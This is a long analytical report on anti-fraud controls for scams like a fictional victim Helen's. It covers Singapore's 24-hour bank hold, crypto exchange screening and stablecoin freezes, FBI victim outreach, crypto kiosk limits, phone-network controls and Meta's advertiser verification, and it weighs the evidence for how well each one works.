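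Two restriction orders are too few to have affected national losses. The police rely mainly on persuasion. In the first half of 2025, they texted alerts to more than 14,200 potential victims whom banks had flagged, Fintech News Singapore reports. A restriction order is useful for the rare victim whom no one can persuade to stop paying.

### Singapore's 24-hour hold

On 15 October 2025, Singapore's major banks adopted a rule to slow the rapid draining of accounts. According to OCBC's *Safety and Security* page, the bank rejects digital transfers or holds them for 24 hours once more than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 (about US$38,700) has gone out within a day. A hold gives the customer time to cancel.

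The rule would not have helped Helen, because her balance was far below the threshold. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks' Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) explains that a lower threshold could produce too many false alerts and inconvenience most customers. The banks dealt with this base-rate problem by protecting only large balances.

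A patient criminal can work around the rule. He could ask a victim with S$100,000 to send exactly half on the first day and S$25,000 on the second. The remaining S$25,000 is then below the threshold, and she can send it on the third day. But the bank's other monitoring might catch this, and he would have to keep her deceived for three days instead of one.

Police figures for the first half of 2026, the first full half-year under the rule, show a clear improvement in most types of scam.

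| Singapore | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scam cases | 19,644 | 16,821 | −14% |
| All scam losses | S$500.2m | S$410.6m | −18% |
| Losses to fake government officials | S$132.9m | S$90.8m | −32% |
| Losses to business email compromise | S$19.5m | S$57.3m | +193% |

Cases with losses of at least S$100,000 fell by 24.5%, a larger percentage drop than for cases overall, as we would expect if the hold protected large balances. The hold covers only personal accounts, and losses from business email compromise, which mainly affects companies, rose. This contrast is consistent with the hold working, although a few very large thefts could account for much of the rise.

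Other evidence suggests that the hold was not the main cause. Scams that began with a phone call fell by 49%, so criminals were getting through to fewer people. The police credit several measures, including action against phone lines, websites and online platforms. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, losses had also dropped by 17.9% in 2025, although the hold was in force for only the last 11 weeks of that year.

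The 18% fall in losses in the first half of 2026 may also shrink as the police revise their figures. They first put losses in the first half of 2025 at S$456 million, and have since raised that to S$500.2 million. If the 2026 figure rises by the same proportion, the fall will be about 10%.

The police estimate that they and their partners prevented at least S$127.1 million in further losses in the first half of 2026 by contacting victims during scams. If that is right, they saved about 24% of the money that victims would otherwise have lost, but nobody can observe how much more a victim would have paid. In a two-month operation with five banks, the police counted over 600 disrupted scam attempts and more than S$38 million in averted losses (*Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts*, 2026). That is about S$63,000 an attempt, close to the average loss to a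 fake official, although the operation also covered online shopping scams, where the average loss is around S$2,200. The estimate could still be right if most of the attempts were large, but a comparison with similar customers who received no warning would be much better evidence.

Some criminals avoid digital transfers. Police say scammers still tell victims to pay cash into machines, buy luxury watches, or hand over cash, gold or a bank card and its PIN. The 24-hour rule applies only to payments through banking apps and websites.

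### Access to one's own money

OCBC's customers cannot opt out of the hold. The banks exempt some regular payments, such as standing instructions, but warned that genuine transfers would also face delays (Association of Banks in Singapore, *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025*, 2025). One newspaper reader objected that the rule applied even to transfers between a customer's own accounts at different banks. The banks and the regulator replied that they could not verify who owned an account at another bank, Fintech News Singapore reports. The rule inconveniences honest savers, but it is also the one most likely to catch a victim whom a fraudster has coached into opening a new account in her own name.

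UK firms told Frontier about similar complaints. One said that it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before" and that this was a nuisance for customers. Delays particularly worry businesses because they can hold up wages, supplies or a property purchase. A consumer group described a victim with very limited mobility who depended on online banking, and for whom losing access would be far worse than a late payment.

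Friction can also cost shops sales, even though they play no part in the scams it is meant to prevent. One open banking company gave Frontier examples of payment processes with six to 16 screens. After one bank began asking customers to use a card reader for their first payment to a merchant, the share of payments completed fell by around ten percentage points. One customer lost access to online banking after a £13 purchase, although that may have been an isolated error.

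There is little sign of wider harm so far. In the year after the refund rule began, the number of Faster Payments grew by 12% and their total value by 8%. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, reported relatively few complaints about delays. Some customers who complained about an intervention later accepted that the bank had been trying to protect them. This evidence is weak, because few people complain to an ombudsman about a payment that arrived a day late, and total payments can grow while a small group of customers suffers badly.

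Wrongly freezing an account does more damage than delaying a payment, because the owner may be unable to receive wages or pay rent. Frontier judged that the risk of firms shutting out honest customers was limited, partly because several large firms said they did not expect their controls to affect access much. When Singapore's parliament debated new police powers in September 2026, members worried that innocent people could lose the use of their accounts, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026).

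UK banks also have a financial reason to hold too many payments. If Helen's bank misses her fraud, it pays about £4,000, half of her refund. If it wrongly delays an honest £8,000 payment, it owes the customer only the resulting interest and charges, such as a £12 late fee, and nothing for wider losses such as a missed investment. On those sums alone, the bank is better off holding any payment with more than a 0.3% chance of being fraudulent. Staff time and annoyed customers raise that threshold, and the legal requirement to have reasonable grounds for a delay should raise it much further. The FCA expects firms to record why they delayed each payment, for how long and whether it eventually went through. If it published those records by firm, customers could see which banks were stopping too many honest payments.

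## What can crypto exchanges, stablecoin issuers and kiosk operators stop?

A UK bank has less reason to hold a payment to a crypto exchange than a payment to a stranger, because the refund rule does not cover payments to exchanges. The payment also looks harmless because it goes to a known company, into an account in the customer's own name. Crypto transfers cannot be reversed, so a firm must either stop the money before the victim sends it on or intercept it afterwards.

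### From a bank account to a criminal's wallet

Suppose Helen's caller says that criminals inside her bank are watching her account and that crypto is the only safe place for her £8,000. He stays on the line while she opens an account at an exchange, a company that sells crypto and stores it for customers. The money then moves in five steps:

1. Helen transfers £8,000 from her bank to the exchange.
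2. She buys a stablecoin, a token whose issuer promises to redeem it for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar.
3. She withdraws the tokens to an address the caller gives her. An address is a string of characters that works like an account number, but anyone can create one without applying to a company.
4. The criminals move the tokens through several more addresses, and may swap them for another kind of crypto on the way. Each move is called a hop.
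5. The tokens reach an account at a second exchange, where somebody sells them for ordinary money.

| Firm | What it can see | What it can do | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen's bank | Her payment history and the name of the exchange | Hold, cap or refuse the transfer | Prevents it |
| Helen's exchange | A new account, emptied at once to an outside address | Delay or refuse the withdrawal | Prevents it |
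| Stablecoin issuer | Every address that holds its token | Freeze the tokens at an address | May recover the money |
| Criminal's exchange | Who opened the account and where the tokens came from | Freeze the account | May recover the money |

The last two firms can act only after Helen has lost the money, and usually only if someone has linked the address to fraud in time. Tracing the tokens does not recover them unless one of these firms freezes them.

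The FBI received 181,565 complaints involving crypto in 2025, 21% more than in 2024, with losses of $11.4 billion, up 22%. The average loss was $62,604, and 18,589 people lost more than $100,000. Some types of fraud rely on crypto far more than others.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | Losses where the complaint mentions crypto | Share of all losses to that fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $7,278m | 84% |
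| Fake technical support | $1,226m | 57% |
| Confidence and romance | $395m | 42% |
| Government impersonation | $281m | 35% |
| Business email compromise | $84m | 3% |

The shares are approximate because the label applies to any complaint that mentions crypto, even if the victim paid partly in another way. But better controls at exchanges could help someone who gets a call from a fake official much more than a company that pays a fake invoice.

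### The bank's chance to stop the transfer

Banks know which accounts belong to the large exchanges, so they can apply one rule to all payments to them without judging each one. Several banks in Britain and Australia have capped what a customer can send to exchanges. With a cap of £1,000 a day, Helen would need eight days to send her £8,000, and the caller would have to keep her convinced the whole time. A cap works even if she lies about the payment, but it delays honest investors just as much.

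Caps do less to prevent small losses. Frontier Economics estimates that the average UK claim over a payment to an exchange was about £2,900 in 2025, and someone could lose that much in three days under a £1,000 daily cap. Caps may be one reason losses from these payments have fallen slightly while the number of claims has grown, though criminals turning to smaller scams would have the same effect.

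A cap at one bank also leaves the victim free to pay from another. The exchange sees every deposit to Helen's account, whichever bank it comes from, and can stop the tokens from leaving.

### How an exchange screens an address

When Helen asks to withdraw her tokens, the exchange can check the destination address with screening software. The software uses lists of addresses that victims, police and investigators have linked to fraud, and looks for other addresses that the same people probably control.

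If two Bitcoin addresses jointly pay for one transaction, the same person almost certainly controls both. Ethereum, the network that carries many stablecoins, requires a different method. *The Dark Art of Financial Disguise in Web3* (2025) explains that most reputable exchanges give each customer a unique deposit address. Two outside addresses that pay into the same deposit address therefore probably belong to one person. This inference can be wrong because some exchanges have reused a deposit address for several customers.

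The software combines these links into a risk score. An address scores higher if it received money directly from a reported fraud than if the money passed through several other addresses first. The exchange chooses a threshold above which it will question, delay or refuse a withdrawal. As at a bank, a lower threshold also stops more withdrawals by honest customers.

This check fails on a new address. If the caller created the address that morning and Helen is the first to pay into it, nobody has reported it and it has no history to score. It looks just like the wallet of an honest customer who holds her own crypto. Criminals can create a new address for every victim at almost no cost, which makes addresses even easier to replace than mule accounts.

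Delaying withdrawals would make screening more useful. Suppose the caller uses the same new address for ten victims in a day. By evening he may have moved the first victims' tokens to a collection address that investigators already know, and the software could then link the new address to the fraud. If Helen's exchange had held her withdrawal for 24 hours, it could still cancel the transfer. The delay wouldn't help the software identify an address created for Helen alone, but it would give her a night to think. The main drawback for honest customers is that they couldn't sell elsewhere if the price fell during the delay.

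Exchanges must also pass on the names and account details of senders and recipients when they transfer crypto to one another. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, calls for this "travel rule". If the caller's crypto address belonged to an account at another exchange, Helen's exchange could learn the account holder's name and compare it with the name of the person she thinks she is paying.

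The rule is of little use if the caller holds the tokens in his own wallet, because no company can confirm who owns the address. The exchange can ask Helen, but she will say the wallet is hers, because the caller has told her it is her new safe account.

### The small payments before a large loss

The money that scammers send to victims is another possible warning sign for exchanges. In romance-baiting scams, the fake investment platform often lets the victim withdraw a small "profit" early on, to convince them that the money is real. Griffin and Mei, in *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, found traces of these payments by following money through addresses that victims had reported. Between 2021 and 2023, the scam networks sent exchange accounts about 98,700 payments a year of under $10,000 each, commonly in round sums such as $100 or $500. About 32,700 a year went to exchanges that serve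 American customers, mainly Coinbase and Crypto.com.

Griffin and Mei infer from the size and pattern of these payments that they went to victims, and some may have gone to the scammers' own accounts. But 78% came from addresses used in more than ten of these transactions, so an exchange that kept a record of those addresses could have recognised many of the later payments. It could then have warned the customer before she sent her savings.

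This is the most promising use of tracing for prevention because it identifies a likely victim while most of her money is still in her account. It would not help Helen, whose caller wants all her money in one afternoon and has no reason to send her any first.

### Where the stolen crypto goes

Griffin and Mei began with 4,512 Ethereum addresses that scammers had told victims to pay and that together had received $8.3 billion. They followed the money through up to five transfers, until it reached a deposit address at an exchange. They stopped at any address with more than 2,000 transactions, since it probably belonged to a service handling many people's money.

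The researchers assumed that a deposit address probably belonged to scammers if it had received more than $100,000, because scammers are unlikely to pay a victim that much. They then added other deposit addresses that the same senders had paid. These addresses received an average of $27.8 billion a year between 2021 and 2023, mostly at exchanges such as Binance, Huobi and OKX, which critics have accused of weak identity checks.

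The total depends on where Griffin and Mei drew these lines. Stricter limits gave $16.9 billion a year and looser ones gave $33.8 billion. The total also counts money twice if criminals pass it through two exchanges, and it includes money from other crimes that use the same addresses. Griffin and Mei think it is more likely too low than too high, because they stopped tracing at large unidentified addresses and left out Tron, another network that scammers use.

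Their figure for money leaving exchanges that serve Western customers is more useful here. It averaged $5.6 billion a year, in roughly 450,000 transfers of about $12,000 each. It is lower than the $27.8 billion partly because it leaves out victims elsewhere, and it is less likely to include the same money twice. If the figure is right, five exchanges, including Coinbase and Crypto.com, approved most of this flow of scam payments, which an effective withdrawal check might have stopped.

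| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Griffin and Mei, yearly average 2021–23 | $5.6bn | Money traced from five Western exchanges into scam networks |
| FBI, 2025 | $7.2bn | Losses to crypto investment fraud that victims reported |
| Chainalysis, 2024 | At least $9.9bn | Crypto that scammers received worldwide |
| Griffin and Mei, yearly average 2021–23 | $27.8bn | Money reaching exchange accounts linked to scam networks |

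The Chainalysis estimate comes from Nextgov's *FBI notified over 4,300 victims of ‘pig butchering’ crypto scams* (2025). Chainalysis sells monitoring services to exchanges and stablecoin issuers, and Griffin owns a firm that traces and recovers crypto. Both therefore benefit if people believe the problem is large and tracing can help, although Griffin and Mei publish their method and test its assumptions.

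Criminals pay very little to move money through extra hops. Griffin and Mei estimate that network fees took 0.33% of the money sent to exchange accounts, or about $26 on $8,000. This excludes the cost of getting money into and out of exchanges. For comparison, they cite earlier research that put the cost of smuggling euro notes from Europe to Colombia at 7% to 16%.

The last step is easier to control because the money is concentrated at a few firms. The 100 busiest of the 89,583 suspicious deposit addresses received $19.6 billion, about a fifth of the total. Payments in the spam trade were similarly concentrated, with three banks handling most of them. In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty in the United States to disregarding rules against money laundering and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. Griffin and Mei still found scam money reaching exchanges at the end of 2024, so the penalty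 did not stop the flow.

### Freezing stablecoins

A stablecoin issuer can usually block an address from moving the stablecoin, without knowing who owns the address or needing an exchange's cooperation. This is the only one of the four controls that can freeze money in a criminal's own wallet.

The power to freeze stablecoins matters because scammers use them so much. Tether, the largest stablecoin, made up 78% of the $1.7 trillion that passed through the addresses Griffin and Mei linked to the networks, and most of the money was in Tether when it reached the final exchanges. Criminals probably accept the risk of a freeze because Tether keeps a steady value and freezes have been too rare or too slow to worry them.

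Thieves who do expect a freeze quickly convert stablecoins into other assets. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (2026) followed 1,832 payments of more than $1,000 each in a fraud where the criminal creates an address resembling one the victim has paid before, hoping the victim will copy it by mistake. Victims sent $81.7 million in the two main stablecoins, Tether and USDC, and $12.2 million in ether, Ethereum's own currency. When the money left the network of addresses, $47.7 million of it was in ether, more than in any other asset. No company issues ether, so nobody can freeze it at an address.

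Hackers did something similar after stealing about $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. They swapped some tokens for ether, which made a freeze less likely, then moved the money to other networks and through mixers, services that pool many people's crypto to hide where it came from. *Tracing Money Laundering Across DeFi, Bridges, and Mixers on Ethereum* (2026) explains that existing tracing methods can lose track of funds when one transaction includes several token swaps. Investigators may then follow the wrong money or miss some of it.

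Faster freezing would help for a while, then push some scammers into ether or into DAI, a stablecoin that many users believe the authorities cannot seize. Scammers who switched to ether would risk it losing value before they sold it. A mistaken freeze would also hurt a trader who had accepted tainted tokens in good faith.

The amounts frozen so far are small compared with the losses. The US Scam Center Strike Force, a group of federal agencies that pursues the scam compounds in Southeast Asia, had frozen or seized more than $580 million in crypto by February 2026, according to the IRS's *D.C. Scam Center Strike Force seizures of cryptocurrency from Chinese transnational criminals* (2026). That is 8% of what Americans reported losing to crypto investment fraud in 2025. This percentage probably makes the effort look more effective than it is, because the $580 million covers more than one form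 of crypto, some of it may come from earlier years, and many victims never report a loss. Victims also have to prove their claims before they get any of the money back.

### Operation Level Up

The FBI also uses tracing to find people who are still paying. Operation Level Up, which it launched with the Secret Service in January 2024, looks for victims of crypto investment fraud. Agents start with an address from one victim's complaint and use the public record of transactions to find others who have paid into it. Exchanges can help identify them. An agent then calls or emails each person to say that the investment is a scam.

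In 2025 the operation contacted 3,780 victims, 78% of whom did not know they were being defrauded. One was about to withdraw $750,000 from a retirement account, and another was preparing to sell a house to invest $500,000. Agents referred 38 people to specialists for suicide intervention.

The FBI estimates that the calls saved these victims $225.9 million in 2025, and more than $500 million since the operation began. It does not publish how it calculates these figures. It may have added up what each person said they had planned to pay, since it gives the 2025 total to the nearest dollar and quotes the sums that particular victims were about to send.

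| Running total | Victims contacted | Estimated savings | Savings per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 6,475 | $401m | $62,000 |
| FBI report for 2025 | Over 8,000 | Over $500m | About $62,000 |
| April 2026 | Almost 9,000 | $562m | About $62,000 |

The June figures come from the law firm Orrick (2025) and the April ones from the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests*. The average hardly changes, possibly because the FBI multiplies the number of victims by a standard amount. But the average would also stay steady if the totals were sums of thousands of separate estimates.

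A figure based on victims' plans could be too high or too low. Without a call, some victims would have become suspicious or run out of money, and others would have sent far more than they had planned. The total is still plausible. If we credit all of the 2025 savings to the 78% who did not know about the scam, each avoided losing about $77,000 more, compared with the $117,000 that the average person who complained about crypto investment fraud that year had lost.

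The FBI could test the estimate with the same public record. Agents presumably fail to reach some of the victims they identify, and the record would show how much those people went on to send. The difference between that amount and what similar victims sent after getting a call would be a fair measure of the savings.

Even if accurate, the 2025 savings equal about 3% of that year's reported losses to crypto investment fraud. Agents have to trace and persuade people one at a time, and their calls resemble those of criminals who offer to recover lost crypto. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about such offers in 2025, and a growing number of these criminals were posing as government officials. Someone who has learned to distrust such calls may hang up on a real agent.

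Level Up suits frauds that last for weeks, because the first complaint can arrive while other victims are still paying, but Helen's fraud is over before anyone has reported the address.

### Kiosks that turn cash into crypto

A crypto kiosk looks like a cash machine and often stands in a shop or petrol station. The customer feeds in banknotes and scans the code for a crypto address, and the machine sends crypto there. Buying the crypto and sending it happen in one step, and the victim's bank sees only a cash withdrawal. IANS's *US lawmakers target crypto ATM scams* (2026) reports that, at a congressional hearing in July 2026, Representative Bill Foster described elderly victims who withdrew their savings from a bank and put the money into a machine next door.

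The FBI recorded 13,460 complaints involving crypto kiosks in 2025, with losses of $389 million, 58% more than a year earlier. People aged 60 and over lost $257 million of that. The average loss per complaint was about $29,000.

Most of the money deposited at some crypto kiosks may come from fraud. *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Crypto ATM Operator*, from the D.C. Attorney General's Office, says that 93% of deposits at Athena's kiosks in Washington, D.C., came directly from scams, based on the company's data for its first five months there. The typical victim was 71, and the median scam deposit was $8,000. These are a prosecutor's claims about one operator in one city, and scams may make up a smaller share of deposits at other kiosks.

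If the 93% is close to right, the usual objection to friction, that it stops too many genuine payments, hardly applies to Athena's machines. Closing them altogether would stop only about 8 cents of genuine deposits for each dollar of fraud, assuming the 93% also holds by value. Even a good filter on UK bank transfers might stop £17 of genuine payments for each £1 of fraud. Honest customers could still buy crypto from an exchange if the machines closed.

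Most governments have chosen limits over bans. Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, set a limit of A$5,000 on cash deposits and withdrawals at kiosks, along with scam warnings and stricter customer checks (*Scams, fraud and other illicit activity*). In data from nine operators, customers over 50 accounted for almost 72% of the money. Australians make around 150,000 kiosk transactions a year, worth close to A$275 million (AUSTRAC's *Crypto ATM providers to meet minimum standards*), or about A$1,800 each on average. The limit therefore affects only unusually large deposits, which are probably the most suspicious. But a victim can return to the machine and deposit more. One woman found in a police operation that identified 90 kiosk users had lost over A$200,000 (AUSTRAC's *Victims, mules and offenders among 90 crypto ATM users identified*).

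More than two-thirds of American states now limit kiosk transactions, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *New Law Seeks to Protect Against Crypto ATM Fraud Schemes*. But scammers can get around such limits, as they did in Minnesota. From August 2024, the state capped new customers' deposits at $2,000 a day and made operators refund new customers who were defrauded (Johnson, 2025, *New Minnesota Crypto Law Aims to Protect Consumers from Fraud*). Scammers told victims to make several small deposits, taught them to get past the warnings and avoided the rules for new customers. The state's commerce department received 70 complaints in a year, with losses of $540,000. Just under half of the victims got a refund, and those refunds averaged 16% of what they had lost, according to the Minnesota House.

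A Minnesota official called the state's 2024 rules on crypto kiosks "fairly ineffective", Mahoning Matters reports. Minnesota had about 400 kiosks. It banned them from 1 August 2026, and operators must remove them by the end of the year (Cirrone, 2026, *Minnesota's ban on crypto ATMs goes into effect*). Indiana and Tennessee had already introduced bans. The kiosk operator CoinFlip had told Minnesota's legislators that it would support refunds for all scammed customers, not only new ones.

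Kiosk deposit limits are weak partly because of how they define a new customer. Under a law Arizona introduced in September 2025, a customer can deposit $2,000 a day until their wallet is ten days old, and $10,500 a day after that, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Cryptocurrency ATM Fraud*. A scammer could therefore collect $20,000 from a victim in the first ten days and another $10,500 on the eleventh. Arizona also requires operators to use software that screens addresses, but this software, like the software exchanges use, is poor at detecting new scam addresses.

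Wisconsin's 2026 law on crypto kiosks limits every customer to $1,000 a day with each operator and requires a full refund, including fees, if the victim reports the fraud within 30 days. A victim would need eight days to lose $8,000 through one operator, but could lose it faster by using machines from several. According to PBS Wisconsin's *How much is Wisconsin's crypto ATM law limiting scams?*, complaints about kiosk scams have fallen since, but without figures for the change it is hard to know how much the law contributed.

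Refunds have covered only a small part of the losses. Illinois operators had refunded about $750,000 by October 2026, after 453 requests in a little over a year (Miller 2026, *Question of the day*). Arizona's attorney general helped 35 victims recover $171,332 (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Helps Nearly Three Dozen Crypto ATM Scam Victims*). Refunds averaged about $1,700 per request in Illinois and $4,900 per victim in Arizona, while the national average loss was about $29,000. The laws mainly cover new customers, so they may not help the people who lose the most by returning day after day.

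Foster asked the US Treasury's financial crimes unit to examine whether states that ban kiosks have fewer scams. The comparison will need to count scam losses through every kind of payment. A victim who arrives with $8,000 in cash and finds the machine gone might go home and call a relative, or the scammer might send a courier to collect the money. Kiosk losses would fall to zero in both cases, but in the second the victim would still lose the money.

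## What happens when platforms and phone networks are made to act?

Phone networks and online platforms can stop the call, message or advert that starts the fraud before any bank, exchange or kiosk operator can act. Taiwan's government has forced platforms to check who buys their adverts, and scam adverts there have fallen, though many moved to other countries. For a fraud like Helen's, controls on calls and texts probably matter more, but there is less evidence about them.

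### Where UK frauds begin

When banks investigate an APP fraud, they record how the victim thinks it started. UK Finance publishes the totals for a subset of closed cases.

| Where the fraud began | Share of cases, 2022 | Share of cases, 2025 | Share of losses, 2022 | Share of losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 78% | 66% | 36% | 32% |
| Calls and texts | 18% | 17% | 45% | 28% |
| Email | 2% | 1% | 12% | 7% |
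| Other | 1% | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Unknown | 1% | 11% | 4% | 24% |

Most frauds begin online, but these are usually small. Purchase scams made up 71% of all APP cases in 2025 and cost an average of £671. Judging by the shares in the table, frauds that began with a call or text cost on average more than three times as much as those that began online.

The phone matters most for impersonation. According to UK Finance, scams in which criminals pose as police or bank staff often begin with a call or text. On a live call, the criminal can also answer Helen's doubts as they arise and keep her from talking to anyone else.

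Calls and texts also lead to other frauds. If 28% of all APP losses in 2025 began with a call or text, the total was about £161 million, well above the £92.4 million that victims lost to people impersonating the police, banks and other organisations. Some of the rest probably came from cold calls about fake investments.

The share of losses from scams that began by phone has fallen sharply since 2022, while the share with no known origin has grown. Among losses with a known origin, the phone's share still fell, from 47% to 37%. These figures are only a guide, because UK Finance does not check individual records, and a victim who saw an advert and then took a call might name either as the origin.

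### Faked numbers and sender names

Someone who sends texts in bulk can often choose the name shown as the sender. Helen's caller could have sent his text under her bank's name, and her phone might have filed it among the bank's real messages. To prevent this, a sender registry reserves each name for the organisation that registered it, and phone networks block or label texts from anyone else who uses it.

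Networks can also block some calls that show a faked number. A call from abroad that shows a UK landline number is suspicious, and so is any call that shows a number a bank uses only to receive calls. But a British company with an overseas call centre may legitimately show a UK number, so networks have to allow exceptions, which criminals may exploit.

Criminals can also rent real phone numbers. In its *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 3* (2026), the UK communications regulator Ofcom cites its existing guidance that phone companies should check who their customers are before passing numbers on to them.

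None of these controls would stop a man who rings Helen from an ordinary mobile and says he is working from home. But her screen would no longer show the bank's number to support his story, so probably fewer people would believe him. He could also call through an app such as WhatsApp, which the phone networks' controls do not cover.

Phone controls should reduce fraud by fake police officers and bank staff more than any other type. UK cases of this fraud fell by 80%, from 29,406 in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025. UK Finance counts only frauds in which the victim lost money, so its figures can't show whether fewer people received such calls or more people hung up.

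Singapore's police figures are more useful because they count scams that began with a phone call separately. These fell much faster than scams overall in the first half of 2026. Something specific to phones probably contributed, though some gangs may have switched from calls to messages.

A phone network can help banks spot fraud even when it lets the call through. UK Finance describes a scheme called Scams Signal, in which mobile networks send banks information in real time. If a customer is on a long call while setting up a new payee, for example, the bank could consider that alongside other warning signs when it scores the payment. UK Finance gives no figure for the losses the scheme has prevented.

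### Free accounts and paid adverts

On social media, criminals can reach victims through free accounts and messages or through paid adverts. *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a Pulitzer Prizes page, reprints the news agency's 2025 investigation of Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It describes a fraud through a free account, in which a criminal took over the Facebook profile of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to boast of crypto profits. By her estimate, Meta received more than 100 reports about the account. It was still active about a month later, when a former colleague told her he had lost C$40,000 (about $28,000). He thought he was talking to a trusted friend. At least four other colleagues lost money before Meta took the account down.

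Meta could have stopped that fraud without better detection software, because users were already reporting it. In 2023, its safety staff estimated that users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports.

Platforms know more about people who buy adverts, because they take payment from them. Advertiser verification means checking who those people are before their adverts run. Ofcom proposes in a draft code that the largest platforms confirm that each new advertiser works for, or on behalf of, the organisation it is advertising. Someone who wants to advertise as Helen's bank might have to enter a code sent to an email address at the bank's domain. A platform could also check whether a payment card belongs to the company, or whether the official register lists the advertiser as one of its officers.

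Such a check is harder to beat than the banks' payee name check, because criminals can open an account in a name that sounds like a bank's but cannot easily read the bank's email. They could still hijack a genuine advertiser's account or invent a company, so Ofcom also wants platforms to look for banned advertisers who return under new names, and to limit the spending or reach of accounts that show signs of fraud.

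Resellers are another weakness. Horwitz paid three advertising agencies $30 or less each to set up Meta accounts, and told them he wanted to break the rules. His adverts, which promised returns of 10% a week, reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, and more than three dozen people got in touch. Meta's system would not let him target Taiwan or Singapore, where the law requires verification. This was one small test, but it suggests that a platform has to check the person behind the advert as well as the agency that places it.

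Platforms can also catch fake celebrity endorsements by comparing the faces in adverts with photographs of public figures. Singapore's government told Reuters that it would extend its rules for platforms, some of which require facial recognition for this purpose. Such comparisons would not catch a fraudster who invents a financial adviser with an unknown face.

### Meta's estimates and its replies

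The Reuters stories draw on four years of internal Meta documents. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said they gave a selective and distorted view, and Fortune (2025) quotes him accusing Reuters of "misconstruing and misrepresenting the facts".

| Subject | Figure in Meta's documents | Meta's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from adverts for scams and banned goods, 2024 | 10.1% of all revenue, or about $16bn | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive", and the true figure was lower |
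| Cost of verifying every advertiser | About $2bn, plus up to 4.8% of revenue lost | Verification is "not a silver bullet", and 70% of revenue comes from verified advertisers |
| Revenue that staff could give up to block suspect advertisers, first half of 2025 | 0.15%, or about $135m | This was a projection and not a hard limit |

Meta has not published a corrected version of the 10.1% figure. The $16 billion includes adverts for illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as fraud. A narrower estimate put revenue from adverts with clear signs of fraud at about $7 billion a year. Victims worldwide probably lose more than that through these adverts, because scammers would not keep buying them at a loss unless many were paying with stolen cards.

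Meta bans an advertiser only if its software estimates at least a 95% chance of fraud. Below that level, it charges suspected fraudsters more in the auctions that decide which adverts people see. Stone says the higher charges make these advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

UK banks have very different incentives from Meta. Helen's bank would have to pay half of her refund, so on those sums alone it gains by holding any payment with more than a 0.3% chance of being fraudulent. Meta refunds nobody and loses income when it bans an advertiser. Meta should require more certainty before a permanent ban, which is much harsher than a delayed payment. But it could use milder measures, such as spending limits or a human check before an advert runs, when the chance of fraud is well below 95%.

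Events in China suggest that Meta could have blocked many more bad adverts. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams, gambling and other banned content from 19% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and dropped a freeze on new Chinese agencies. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

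The $2 billion cost of verification was about 1.2% of Meta's 2024 revenue, but the possible loss of advertising income was nearly $8 billion. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, although its staff thought laws making it liable for users' losses in Europe and Britain could cost up to $9.3 billion. Meta chose to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

### Taiwan's verification rules

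A 2023 law in Taiwan required platforms to verify people who advertised financial products. When Meta's response did not satisfy regulators, they extended the requirement to all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and it rushed to meet the deadline.

Meta and the Taiwanese government give very different figures for how much scam adverts fell under mandatory verification. Reuters reports that Meta's own tests found an immediate fall of up to 29% in markets with the requirement. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs says that investment scam adverts fell by 96% and those involving identity impersonation by 94%.

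The 29% is the better guide to what verification can do by itself. The ministry's figures cover two types of scam over about a year, during which Taiwan also began scanning Meta's adverts with its own AI system, opened a public reporting site and set up partnerships to detect scams. Verification alone was unlikely to remove nearly all scam adverts, since Meta's analysts found that verified advertisers in Taiwan still produced half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones.

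The fines have been small so far. Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations in 2025, while Meta had been earning $342 million a year there from adverts that broke its rules. Campaign Asia's *Meta hit with second fine in Taiwan over Facebook ad transparency issues* reports that the largest fine, NT$15 million (about $513,000), was for failing to disclose information about advertisers. Another, of NT$2.5 million, followed 1,763 cases reported by the authorities in Taipei. In 1,686 of them the advert lacked proper information about the advertiser, and in the other 77 Meta missed the deadline for removing it, according to TVBS News. The threat of much larger fines probably did more to change Meta's behaviour than the fines it paid.

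### Where the adverts went

Many fraudulent advertisers target several countries at once. If the law keeps an unverified advertiser out of Taiwan, Meta's system shows the same adverts more often elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang pays for one million showings spread evenly across ten countries. If one country blocks the adverts and the gang's budget stays the same, Meta shows them about 11% more often in each of the other nine. The total is still one million, and Meta earns the same amount.

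Meta's staff reported this effect in their own experiments. In one document, they noted that revenue had moved to the remaining countries and added, "This would go for harm as well." They concluded that verification would mostly relocate scams unless every country enforced it. Rules in a large market should reduce scams more than Taiwan's, because they leave fewer people for gangs to target.

Fraud may also move between platforms. Google says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers, and according to PPC Land, Google has had a separate check for financial advertisers in the UK since 2021. In April 2025, Meta staff who reviewed fraudsters' online forums concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. They did not say why, but weaker verification is an obvious possible reason.

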